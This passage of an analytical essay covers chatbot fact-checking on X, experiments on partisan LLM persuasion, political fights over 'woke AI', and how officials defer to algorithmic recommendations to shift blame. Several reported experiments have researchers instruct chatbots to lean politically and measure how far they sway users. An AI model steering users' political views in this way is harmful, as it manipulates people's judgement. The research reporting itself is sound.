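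Their choice may have helped their own side less than they hoped. Users of both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. Earlier research found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters. But the two bots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false, so a user who disliked one bot's verdict could get the opposite from the other.

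To judge accuracy, the researchers compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so Grok fell about ten points short of the human rate and Perplexity about six. The versions of Grok that programmers can call directly came close to the human rate. These figures are for the 2025 bots, and later models may have closed the gap.

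The researchers also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in earlier studies. However, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when told it came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity. Some readers, then, already saw Grok as partisan but still took Perplexity for a neutral service.

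The public argument around these bots is smaller than the number of requests suggests. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first twelve weeks on X. Almost 80% of the prompts were replies in existing threads. Requests for information made up 36.6% of the total, requests to verify a claim 17.8%, and prompts that drew Grok into a debate, such as "Who is right?", 12.5%. Politics was the most common topic, at 38.0%. These shares are approximate because an LLM classified the prompts and only partly agreed with the two research assistants who checked it. Of the users, 76.8% asked Grok only once, and its replies typically reached small audiences, so if a verdict settled an argument at all, it was usually only for the person who had asked.

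Outside X, people use chatbots for politics in more routine ways. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9%. In these, users mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and seldom stated an opinion. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump, Americans did not talk politics with chatbots much more often, but those who did expressed more opinions, stronger feelings and more extreme positions. The collections are not representative of all users, and one consists of conversations that people chose to share. Even so, they suggest that most people who discuss politics with a chatbot want practical help, and that relatively few want it to judge which side is right.

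### Fact-checkers with a declared side

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent LLMs*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested whether a slanted chatbot influences only its own side, as it would if people discounted every machine they thought partisan. They ran two experiments with 705 Americans, using two fact-checking chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT 5.1. They told one to reflect left-leaning views and the other right-leaning ones, and limited each to news sites from its own side. They didn't tell participants which way the bots leaned, but they showed them a list of outlets that each bot relied on, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and most participants worked out the slant.

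Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first experiment, everyone used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot. In the second, where participants picked one, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
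|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The bots changed opinions across party lines, even when they were wrong. Wrongly labeling a true headline false lowered trust in it about as much as correctly labeling it true raised trust. Both bots were right about most headlines, partly because the researchers had them consult professional fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. A chatbot without that instruction could do much more damage.

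The bot's perceived politics made a noticeable difference in one situation, when a true headline suited the other party. People gained less trust in the headline if the bot that confirmed it also seemed to belong to that party, and more if the bot seemed moderate. It is sensible to discount a partisan source in this way. For false headlines, the perceived political distance between user and bot made no difference.

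Some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it, since they gave the second rating minutes after the first and nobody rated the headlines twice without talking to a bot. The headlines also concerned matters of fact, which a reader can check by clicking on sources. People might resist a partisan bot's verdict far more strongly on a question that sources can't settle, such as whether a county should close Hillcrest.

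### What a warning of bias does

Disputes about values and expert judgment are more typical of the decisions that partisans try to make look objective. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, chose six questions on which many voters disagree with most academic economists, including rent control, trade deficits and whether tax cuts pay for themselves. In December 2025 and January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the economists on at least one question discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they had told to argue for the economists' position and remain truthful.

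Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another group read that language models can be biased in no particular direction and that companies try to correct this. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. One of these groups also read about the possible political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party (Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

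Agreement with the mistaken view, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning, by 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore cut the model's influence by 28%. The share of people who dropped their view entirely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. A general statement that models can be biased reduced the model's influence much less than a statement that this model favoured the other side.

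The transcripts suggest why. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, treating the conversation as a contest, though the researchers had expected that they might write off a biased chatbot and stop making an effort. The stronger warning also affected views beyond the chatbot itself, lowering support for politicians who use AI to gather information on policy by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

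A short warning that the chatbot sided with people's political opponents made it less persuasive, which should reassure anyone who fears that chatbots will steer voters unopposed. But the chatbot was arguing for the expert consensus, so the warning also helped people hold on to mistaken beliefs. The chatbot still kept almost three-quarters of its persuasive effect, so someone who wants to use a chatbot's authority would lose only part of it if opponents called it biased.

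Campaigns that use AI openly can instead put people off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. The contact came from either a person or a chatbot, and its stated purpose was either to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people judged outreach by chatbot to be less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and thought worse of the organisation behind it, but they did not report being less willing to take part in the conversation.

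Participants were reacting to a description, so the experiment cannot show how they would treat a polite, useful chatbot. The result fits the interest-rate survey. Many people will accept a machine as a substitute for a biased official, but they dislike one that openly works for a party. A campaign or ministry that knows this has a motive to present its machine as neutral or to hide it. Laws that require campaigns to disclose AI would prevent them from hiding it, but would also expose campaigns that used AI honestly to public disapproval.

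### Missouri's ranking of presidents

Politicians have begun to attack the chatbots' neutrality, doing in public what the experimenters did with a short message. Bailey (2025), then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on July 9 to complain about chatbots' responses to a request to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. He sent similar letters to Google, Meta and OpenAI and accused the companies of spreading "fake news" by placing Trump last, according to JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*. The bots had cited Trump's use of the word "shylock" and his association with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes.

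Bailey called the ranking "objectively" wrong. He cited Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, treats the letter as an official's attempt to make a company change its speech.

Neither list of facts settles the ranking, because ranking presidents on antisemitism requires deciding how much weight to give a remark or a dinner guest relative to an embassy or a treaty. That decision is as political as the choice of *w* in the library formula, and a chatbot that returns only a ranking hides it. Bailey objected to the hidden weighting only because it put Trump last, and then claimed that the opposite answer was objective.

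The stronger side of Bailey's legal theory concerned how companies described their chatbots. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes it as a threat to pursue the companies for deceptive business practices, on the ground that they had presented their chatbots as tools that "simply ferret out facts". If a company does sell its product that way, a customer may well mistake a contested ranking for a factual finding. The reasonable remedy would be for the company to stop promising neutral facts, or for the chatbot to explain its criteria. Platformer also noted an awkward contrast between Bailey's complaint, which implied that companies were not censoring their chatbots enough, and Republican congressman Jim Jordan's campaign against technology companies for disadvantaging right-wing views.

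### Measured slant and the "woke AI" order

Conservatives have better evidence of bias than the ranking of presidents. DiGiuseppe and Robison point to several studies that found a leftward slant in models' answers on American politics. In one, published in 2024, David Rozado gave 24 chatbots political orientation tests, and most scored left of centre. Fabio Motoki and colleagues had ChatGPT answer a political questionnaire both as itself and in the role of a party supporter, and its ordinary answers resembled those it gave as a Democrat. The six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study also leaned left.

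Tests of this kind measure how close a model's answers come to one party's, but not whether people see those answers as partisan. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw most models as leaning left, including Democrats, though they saw it less strongly. When the researchers instructed the models to answer neutrally, people perceived less slant. Among people who had read no warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party, but most people in that group did not yet have strong opinions about it.

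Democrats have made a different complaint, that models reproduce prejudices in human-written text. American researchers have found gender and racial bias in models' summaries of political news. A model could show both kinds of bias, giving left-leaning answers about abortion and stereotyped descriptions of women in politics.

Companies' own tests use yet another definition. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gave models paired requests from opposite sides, such as an argument for each party's health policy, and compared how fully and seriously they answered each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Anthropic's own models 94% and 95%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. One weakness is that Anthropic used one of its own Claude models for the main scoring. More important, a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still lean one way when asked for its own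 view. It can also give an accurate answer that one party's voters consider biased because they reject the facts. No score on these tests is enough to justify a company or government calling a model simply "neutral".

The US government nevertheless made neutrality a requirement for the LLMs it buys. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that told agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". In December the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into their contracts. According to a Reuters headline that DiGiuseppe and Robison cite, sellers would have to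 measure political bias in their models.

There is a fair case for such a rule. Taxpayers of both parties pay for the software, the evidence of slant is real, and any customer may set conditions for what it buys. The order covers purchases by agencies, not what companies offer the public. Sellers can comply by disclosing the instructions and tests behind a model, and a model may express a partisan judgment when a user asks for one. This disclosure would help critics of any administration see how someone had steered the model.

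The order's definition names one side's programme as its example of dogma and gives no example from the other side, so an official can call a model biased for defending diversity policies and neutral for attacking them. The humanities grants showed how broadly staff can apply the term "DEI" when they leave it undefined. A later president could substitute a different example and keep the rest. A company with large federal contracts also has a reason to keep its model from giving answers that the current administration might dislike. An agency could then quote the model's answers as the view of a certified neutral system, even though the government had helped to shape them.

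### Approval from both sides

AI still appeals to people who distrust the human alternative, despite the partisan fight over it. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with false claims* (Hegemann, 2025) reports that AI fact-checks did more than traditional ones to make Republicans less likely to share false information from other Republicans. An earlier experiment that He and colleagues cite suggests a possible reason. Among people who had little trust in news organisations, warning labels from a generic AI reduced trust in a headline more than labels from other sources did. For them, the AI only had to seem less partisan than journalists, not strictly neutral.

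Some AI-written text also passes a stricter test, which requires approval from people who usually disagree. X lets volunteers attach explanatory notes to misleading posts, in a system called Community Notes. Other volunteers rate each note, and a program fits their ratings to a published formula:

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, *i_u* is how generous a rater is, and *i_n* is how helpful the note is in general. The last term captures shared viewpoint. The program uses past ratings to place raters and notes on a scale, and the term is large when a rater and a note are far out on the same side. X shows the note to everyone only if *i_n* is high enough, so high ratings from only one side do not count for much.

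A simplified example leaves out μ and *i_u* and puts every rater at either +1 or −1 on the scale. Every rater at +1 approves of note A and every rater at −1 rejects it, which gives *i_n* = 0.5 and *f_n* = 0.5. In each group, 80% of raters approve of note B, which gives *i_n* = 0.8 and *f_n* = 0. If nine in ten raters are at +1, 90% of all raters approve of note A and 80% approve of note B, but the program ranks B higher because its *i_n* is higher.

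X began admitting AI programs as note writers in September 2025. Indicator reports that they wrote an average of 11% of the notes rated "helpful" in December and about 18% in the first weeks of January 2026. Under the formula, each of those notes needed support from raters with differing records. This is the best evidence so far that AI-written text can satisfy both camps in a real political setting.

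This evidence is still limited. The program's scale follows patterns of past ratings, which may match party lines only roughly. The share of successful notes also doesn't show how often a program's notes fail, since a program can submit many notes for each one that succeeds. Part of the increase may come from people leaving. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimate that requests for notes, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell relative to the earlier trend in the three months after Grok arrived on X. But Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the posts Grok and the notes addressed, and regard the two as complements.

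The raters were also approving particular texts that they could check against the sources, not accepting a machine as judge. An AI-written note that favours one side stays hidden until people from the other side have read it and agreed with it. But a county can publish a chatbot's verdict on Hillcrest without approval from anyone in the neighbourhood.

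## Why officials follow a machine's advice and whether it takes the blame

An official who receives a risk score or an AI recommendation has to follow it or set it aside, and either choice leaves a record. The law professor Harry Surden argued in 2021 that this record gives a judge a reason to follow a score she doubts. If she releases a defendant whom the tool rated as high risk and he commits a crime, her critics can point to a precise number that she overrode. Surden concluded that "the safer route for the judge is to simply adopt the automated recommendation" (quoted in Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, 2024).

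### The cost of overriding a score

In this invented example, a judge can make two kinds of mistake. If she releases someone who is then rearrested, bad press and angry voters cause her 100 points of trouble. If she jails someone who would not have been rearrested, she gets 20 points of trouble, because few people will ever know. She has seen the whole file, including the score, and puts this defendant's chance of rearrest at 10%.

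Without a recommendation, the expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10 points if she releases him and 0.90 × 20 = 18 if she jails him, so she releases him. Now suppose the tool recommends jail, and she loses another 100 points if she rejects its advice and turns out to be wrong. The expected loss from releasing him rises to 0.10 × 200 = 20, while the expected loss from jailing him is still 18. She jails him, although her estimate has not changed and she still thinks the advice is wrong.

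A recommendation to release works the other way if it gives her an excuse. The table assumes that the excuse halves her trouble when a released defendant is rearrested:

| Advice on file | Cost to the judge if a released defendant is rearrested | She releases anyone whose chance of rearrest is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 16.7% |
| Jail | 200 | 9.1% |
| Release | 50 | 28.6% |

The advice to jail changes the judge's decision only for defendants whose risk she puts between 9.1% and 16.7%. Whoever sets the cut-off for "high risk" can influence these close cases without giving her an order.

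*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) turns this reasoning into a general model. A designer builds an algorithm that recommends a safe or a risky action, and a decision-maker who knows things the algorithm doesn't makes the final choice. The decision-maker faces an extra penalty for a mistake made against the advice. This penalty may come from audits and public criticism, or from people feeling losses more strongly than equal gains and measuring both from the advice. In the model, people follow the advice too often and make too little use of their own knowledge, such as what a judge learned by questioning the defendant.

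The proposed remedies are for the designer to make fewer recommendations of the option that is risky to override, and to give no recommendation when the algorithm is least certain. In the example, the judge would keep her own threshold of 16.7% if the tool gave no advice on borderline defendants. A designer who wanted more people in jail would do the reverse and recommend jail in every close case.

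### Bail decisions in Kentucky

A natural experiment suggests that recommendations change what judges do. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. A court officer telephoned the judge within a day of an arrest and described the case, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could mention whether the state's risk score was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). From June 2011, a state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. A judge who disagreed only had to give a short reason, such as "flight risk".

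Before the law, judges set no money bail in about 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards that rate rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, while the rate for high-risk cases hardly changed.

The rise might have had another cause, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had ignored. To deal with this, Albright compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. Even before the law, judges were 6.5 points more likely to be lenient with the moderate group, partly because of the label. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points. The extra 6.2 points amount to about 40% of the 16% rate just above the cut-off. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases, and corrected for the rest. That left an increase of 30% to 40% in lenient decisions for marginal cases. (A 2024 draft put it at 50%, and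 other researchers still quote that figure.)

Judges already knew the risk levels in most cases, so they learned little about the defendants from the recommendation. Albright argues that it made a visible mistake less damaging to them, because a judge whose released defendant caused trouble could say that the state had recommended release. Albright called this "reputational cover" in an earlier draft, and told McKay (2025) in an interview for *Who decides?* that some of the blame may pass to the legislature.

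Kentucky's judges could point to a statute, and some may simply have done what elected lawmakers asked. The study therefore can't separate the protection from blame that a law gives judges from the protection that a number gives them. The recommendation was also openly political, since lawmakers wanted fewer people in jail and set the cut-off at 14 points. According to Albright, a cut-off that matched the judges' existing habits would have been about 4.

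The effect on jail populations was much smaller. A 2018 American Constitution Society brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found little or no change in incarceration and large differences between judges in how closely they followed the tools. The tools could change judges' decisions without much changing incarceration because some defendants would have paid their bail and gone home anyway, and because the Kentucky judges' new leniency later faded.

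Officials can also be right to follow advice against their own judgment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The incentive Surden describes does the most harm when a judge has a good reason to disagree with the algorithm.

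### Automation bias and selective adherence

Officials may follow a machine's advice because they fear blame, but also because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. Researchers have documented this bias in aviation, where crews missed problems that a system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, and notes that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

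In government offices, the evidence points to a different problem, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people judged teachers partly from a prediction of their performance. In the first, the prediction contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and participants followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, which also varied the teachers' ethnic background, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether a person or an algorithm had made it.

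The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it found no selective adherence either. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that counted foreign nationality against them. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, a plausible explanation that the experiment did not test.

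In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that Dutch police officers using a mock prediction system trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust.

Selective adherence lets officials produce a biased result with an unbiased tool. Suppose a tool recommends a fraud investigation for 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods and is equally accurate in both. Staff follow every recommendation in the neighbourhood they distrust and 60 of the 100 in the other. The agency can truthfully say that the algorithm flagged the same number of people in each place and recommended all 160 investigations. Only the 40 recommendations staff ignored would reveal the difference, and an agency has little reason to publish those.

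Some officials ignore their tools. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, where most judges paid no attention to a new sentencing risk tool and some called it useless. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of this research stresses the influence of the organisations judges work in. Officials have little incentive to follow a score if colleagues, prosecutors and reporters never look at it.

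### Advice written by chatbots

Unlike scores, chatbots give reasons in fluent prose. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. All 44 had taken a course on using AI and could have rejected the advice. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the trial measured how doctors respond to bad advice, not how often a chatbot gives it.

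Unlike a diagnosis, a public spending decision often has no right answer. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) reports an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues with 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. In one task, participants imagined that they were mayors and divided money between public safety, schools, veterans' services and welfare, then talked to a chatbot and could change their budgets. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to lean left or right. Participants who talked to one of these tended to move towards its position, even when it was the opposite of their own party's.

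Nobody in that experiment kept records on the participants playing mayors or would have blamed them for ignoring the chatbot, so fear of blame cannot explain the result. Persuasion is a more likely cause. An aide who briefs a real mayor with a slanted chatbot answer could therefore influence a decision even if the mayor doesn't want to blame a machine for it. But the participants had no staff, voters or fixed commitments on the budget, so a real mayor would probably be harder to persuade.

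### Blame in experiments

Surden's argument depends on the public treating an official more harshly for overriding a machine than for following it. Ozer and colleagues tested this with two American samples of 923 and 1,842 people. Everyone read about a judge who granted probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Participants rated on a ten-point scale how much they blamed the judge.

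People blamed the judge more for following the algorithm's advice to grant probation than for deciding alone, by 9% of the scale. They also blamed the judge more, by about 6% of the scale, for overriding its advice to imprison the driver. These results did not differ reliably from each other or from those for a probation officer's advice. People also blamed the algorithm, but that did not reduce the blame they put on the judge.

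These effects were small, and the advice did not affect whether people said they would vote for the judge. In a second study, with 1,423 people, the differences were even smaller and no longer statistically significant. The experiments don't support the idea that a machine protects the person who follows its advice from blame, but they are only weak evidence that following it increases the blame.

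In the second study, when the judge overrode the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. When the judge followed it, they assigned about 17% less blame. A judge who worries mainly about editors, lawyers and senior colleagues may therefore be right to fear overriding a score, if those groups trust experts more than the average voter does. Many participants who blamed a judge for agreeing with the algorithm thought the judge should have relied on personal judgment, and one wrote that judges "hold the office".

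Studies in other countries disagree:

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues | United States, three samples | Advice from an algorithm did not reduce blame on a judge |
| Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues | Netherlands, 2,483 people | Public bodies were held no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than by staff |
| Tao and colleagues | China, 1,098 people | People blamed authorities less for errors by AI or with its help |

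The Dutch study, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025), also found that people held an agency more responsible when it had built the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. An agency that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to buy its software from a company. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information on citizens' blame* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that AI can take some of the blame. The studies' results may differ because of the country, the type of error or the wording of the question, but no study has compared these factors directly.

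None of these experiments closely resembles a partisan dispute. Ozer and colleagues told their participants who had made the decision, but agency laundering works by hiding that. A newspaper reader who learns that "the system" has cut someone's benefits may never find out which minister chose the threshold. A judge is also one named person with a duty to decide, while responsibility in an agency is spread over the staff who bought a tool, set it up and approved its results. *Responsibility, Rewards, and Sanctions for Public Service Delivery Outcomes* (Albrecht, Korac and colleagues, 2025), a German experiment with 2,277 people that didn't involve algorithms, found that citizens held the office running a service highly responsible for both good and bad results. They held the mayor less responsible, though more so when the service improved.

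The experiment on the judge named no party, but a governor's supporters may accept an excuse that opponents reject. A government can also accept formal responsibility and still lose little at the polls. The Dutch cabinet led by Mark Rutte resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, and two months later Rutte's party again won the most seats. Voters had many other reasons for their choice, so the election does not show that they forgave the government because of the software.

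### The exam grades of 2020

Officials sometimes act as if blame will shift to the machine, whatever the experiments suggest. In March 2020, Britain's Conservative government cancelled school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, formally directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the spread of grades similar to that of previous years as far as possible.

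Teachers sent in a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's formula took the school's grades in that subject from the previous three years, adjusted them for the current pupils' earlier exam results, and assigned them in order of rank. Suppose one pupil in ten at a school usually earned an A and nobody earned an A*. In a class of 20 whose earlier results were similar to those of previous classes, the top two pupils would get As, and even an exceptional pupil would not get an A*. In classes of five or fewer, the formula used the teachers' predictions instead. Such classes were more common at private schools, and the predictions were usually generous.

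When pupils received their A-level results on August 13, about 39% of grades in England were lower than teachers had predicted. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives. Students protested outside Williamson's department and chanted against the algorithm. On August 17 the government dropped the algorithm and gave pupils the higher of their teachers' prediction and the calculated grade. Nine days later, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils at a Leicestershire school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

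Johnson's word "mutant" suggested that the formula had gone wrong by itself, but it had produced roughly the spread of grades that Williamson asked for. Williamson had fair reasons for asking. Without the formula, the share of A and A* grades rose from about 25% to 38% in a year, which made 2020's results hard to compare with those of other years. But to defend the policy, the government would have had to explain why preventing that rise was worth the unfairness to particular pupils, and Johnson avoided that question.

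Johnson made the remark after the government had already given in, and it does not prove that he expected people to blame the algorithm. In the short term, officials' careers suffered most. Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, stepped down on August 25. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the education department's most senior civil servant, would leave because Johnson wanted "fresh official leadership". Williamson stayed in his post for another year.

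Scotland's government, led by the Scottish National Party, had made much the same mistake a week earlier. Its exam authority had used each school's past results to lower about a quarter of teachers' estimates. First Minister Nicola Sturgeon apologised and said that the government "did not get this right", and the education secretary, John Swinney, restored the teachers' grades. Swinney then survived a vote of no confidence. Williamson also kept his job after his prime minister blamed an algorithm, but since Swinney kept his after an apology, blaming the algorithm may have made little difference.

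### The moral crumple zone

Collier and Slater resemble what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the moral and legal blame when an automated system over which they had limited control fails. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person takes the damage and the system and the organisation behind it are protected. The comparison is imperfect because Collier ran the body that designed the formula and had far more control than most people in Elish's examples.

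A clearer case is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the software had failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, then charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had real responsibility for the death, but so did Uber, which expected one bored person to catch the software's mistakes.

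Office workers who approve a machine's recommendations can end up in the same position. In *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, Montgomery (2026) argues that institutions switch between saying that the system acted alone and saying that a person made the decision, depending on which is more convenient. Air Canada tried the first account when it denied responsibility for its chatbot. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday for discrimination after employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday has relied on the second account, saying that its tools only evaluate applicants and that employers decide. On June 22, 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Mobley's claims under California civil rights law and the Americans with Disabilities Act could go ahead.

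In public disputes, officials have also blamed either the software or a member of staff. Government lawyers blamed ChatGPT in the humanities grants case, while Chief Constable Guildford at first blamed an officer for the invented football match. If a department bought a tool, set its threshold and told staff to follow it, a minister could blame either the tool or the staff after a failure.

Montgomery objects to the second account because a reviewer may be able to refuse in theory but not in practice. Someone who has to clear 160 files in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each. If the tool recommends stopping a family's benefits and the reviewer approves, the file will show a human decision. An investigator could check how real that decision was by finding out how long reviewers had, what evidence they could see, how often anyone overrode the tool, and what happened to the people who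 did.

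## When deference to machine judgment grows

Kentucky's bail judges became more lenient when a law turned risk scores into recommendations, while most Pennsylvania judges ignored their state's new sentencing tool. Both groups decide whether people go to jail, so the software alone can hardly explain the difference. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter proposed an explanation that also covers engineers and accountants. He argued that officials turn to strict calculation when they are weak, distrusted and open to attack by outsiders, while secure elites keep their discretion.

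### Porter's thesis

Porter thinks much of the influence ran from government to science, though many people assume that governments took up numbers because measurement had worked so well in physics. Psychologists who studied telepathy or tested schoolchildren, and researchers running drug trials, were among the first to adopt strict statistical tests because outsiders had reason to doubt them. High-energy physicists needed such rules less, since they could rely on what they knew of one another's work. Jerome Ravetz, in *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology), calls them "a community of trust".

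Suppose an unelected official funds one canal and not another, and the losers accuse him of favouritism. He can't answer that voters chose him, but he can say he followed a rule that would have given the same result whoever applied it. Porter called this "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". *Trust in Data Science* (2020), a study of company data teams, quotes the phrase.

To use this defence, the official has to give up the right to adjust results that look wrong to him, because otherwise the losers can make the same complaint again. Nearly every office uses numbers, but the weak ones are not allowed to depart from them. Porter therefore suggested defining an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest.

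Porter uses income tax to explain why citizens put up with rigid rules. He concedes that a panel of wise accountants might set each household's fair share better than a tax code does, but argues that taxpayers would soon notice that people in similar positions paid different amounts, and would suspect abuse. Porter made the same case about welfare in an interview with him and Florin in *The Greatest Number*. If a few officials handed out benefits according to their own sense of need, they might favour people near them without any ill will, and people they saw as different would lose most.

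### Actuaries, French engineers and the Army Corps

In Victorian Britain, some life insurers collected premiums for years and then failed. Parliament asked actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, whether the government could judge a company's soundness by a fixed procedure. Actuaries from the reputable firms said it could not, and warned that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors". *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) reproduces testimony by Charles Ansell, who feared that the post of government actuary would go to a gifted mathematician fresh from university with no experience of insurance.

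The actuaries largely won. By 1874, as The Spectator reported at the time, the law required each company to have an actuary investigate its finances and to send the Board of Trade a summary in a set form. The actuary still chose the method of valuation.

French state engineers relied heavily on calculation but kept their discretion. In the 1840s one of them, Jules Dupuit, worked out how to estimate what a bridge is worth to the people who cross it, an early form of cost-benefit analysis. But outsiders had little power to hold the engineers to a formula. In a review of Porter's book, Hagendijk recounts that Porter attributed the engineers' success to their organisation as an elite built firmly into a centralised state. Many had trained at the École Polytechnique, founded in 1794, which gave them a collective identity, according to *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power*.

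The US Army Corps of Engineers began in a similar position. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* recounts that early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. The cost-benefit law of 1936 changed its habits only gradually. But around 1940, electricity companies and railways began sending representatives to congressional hearings to attack its traffic forecasts, sampling and interest rates. They rarely succeeded, but they forced the Corps to explain its calculations.

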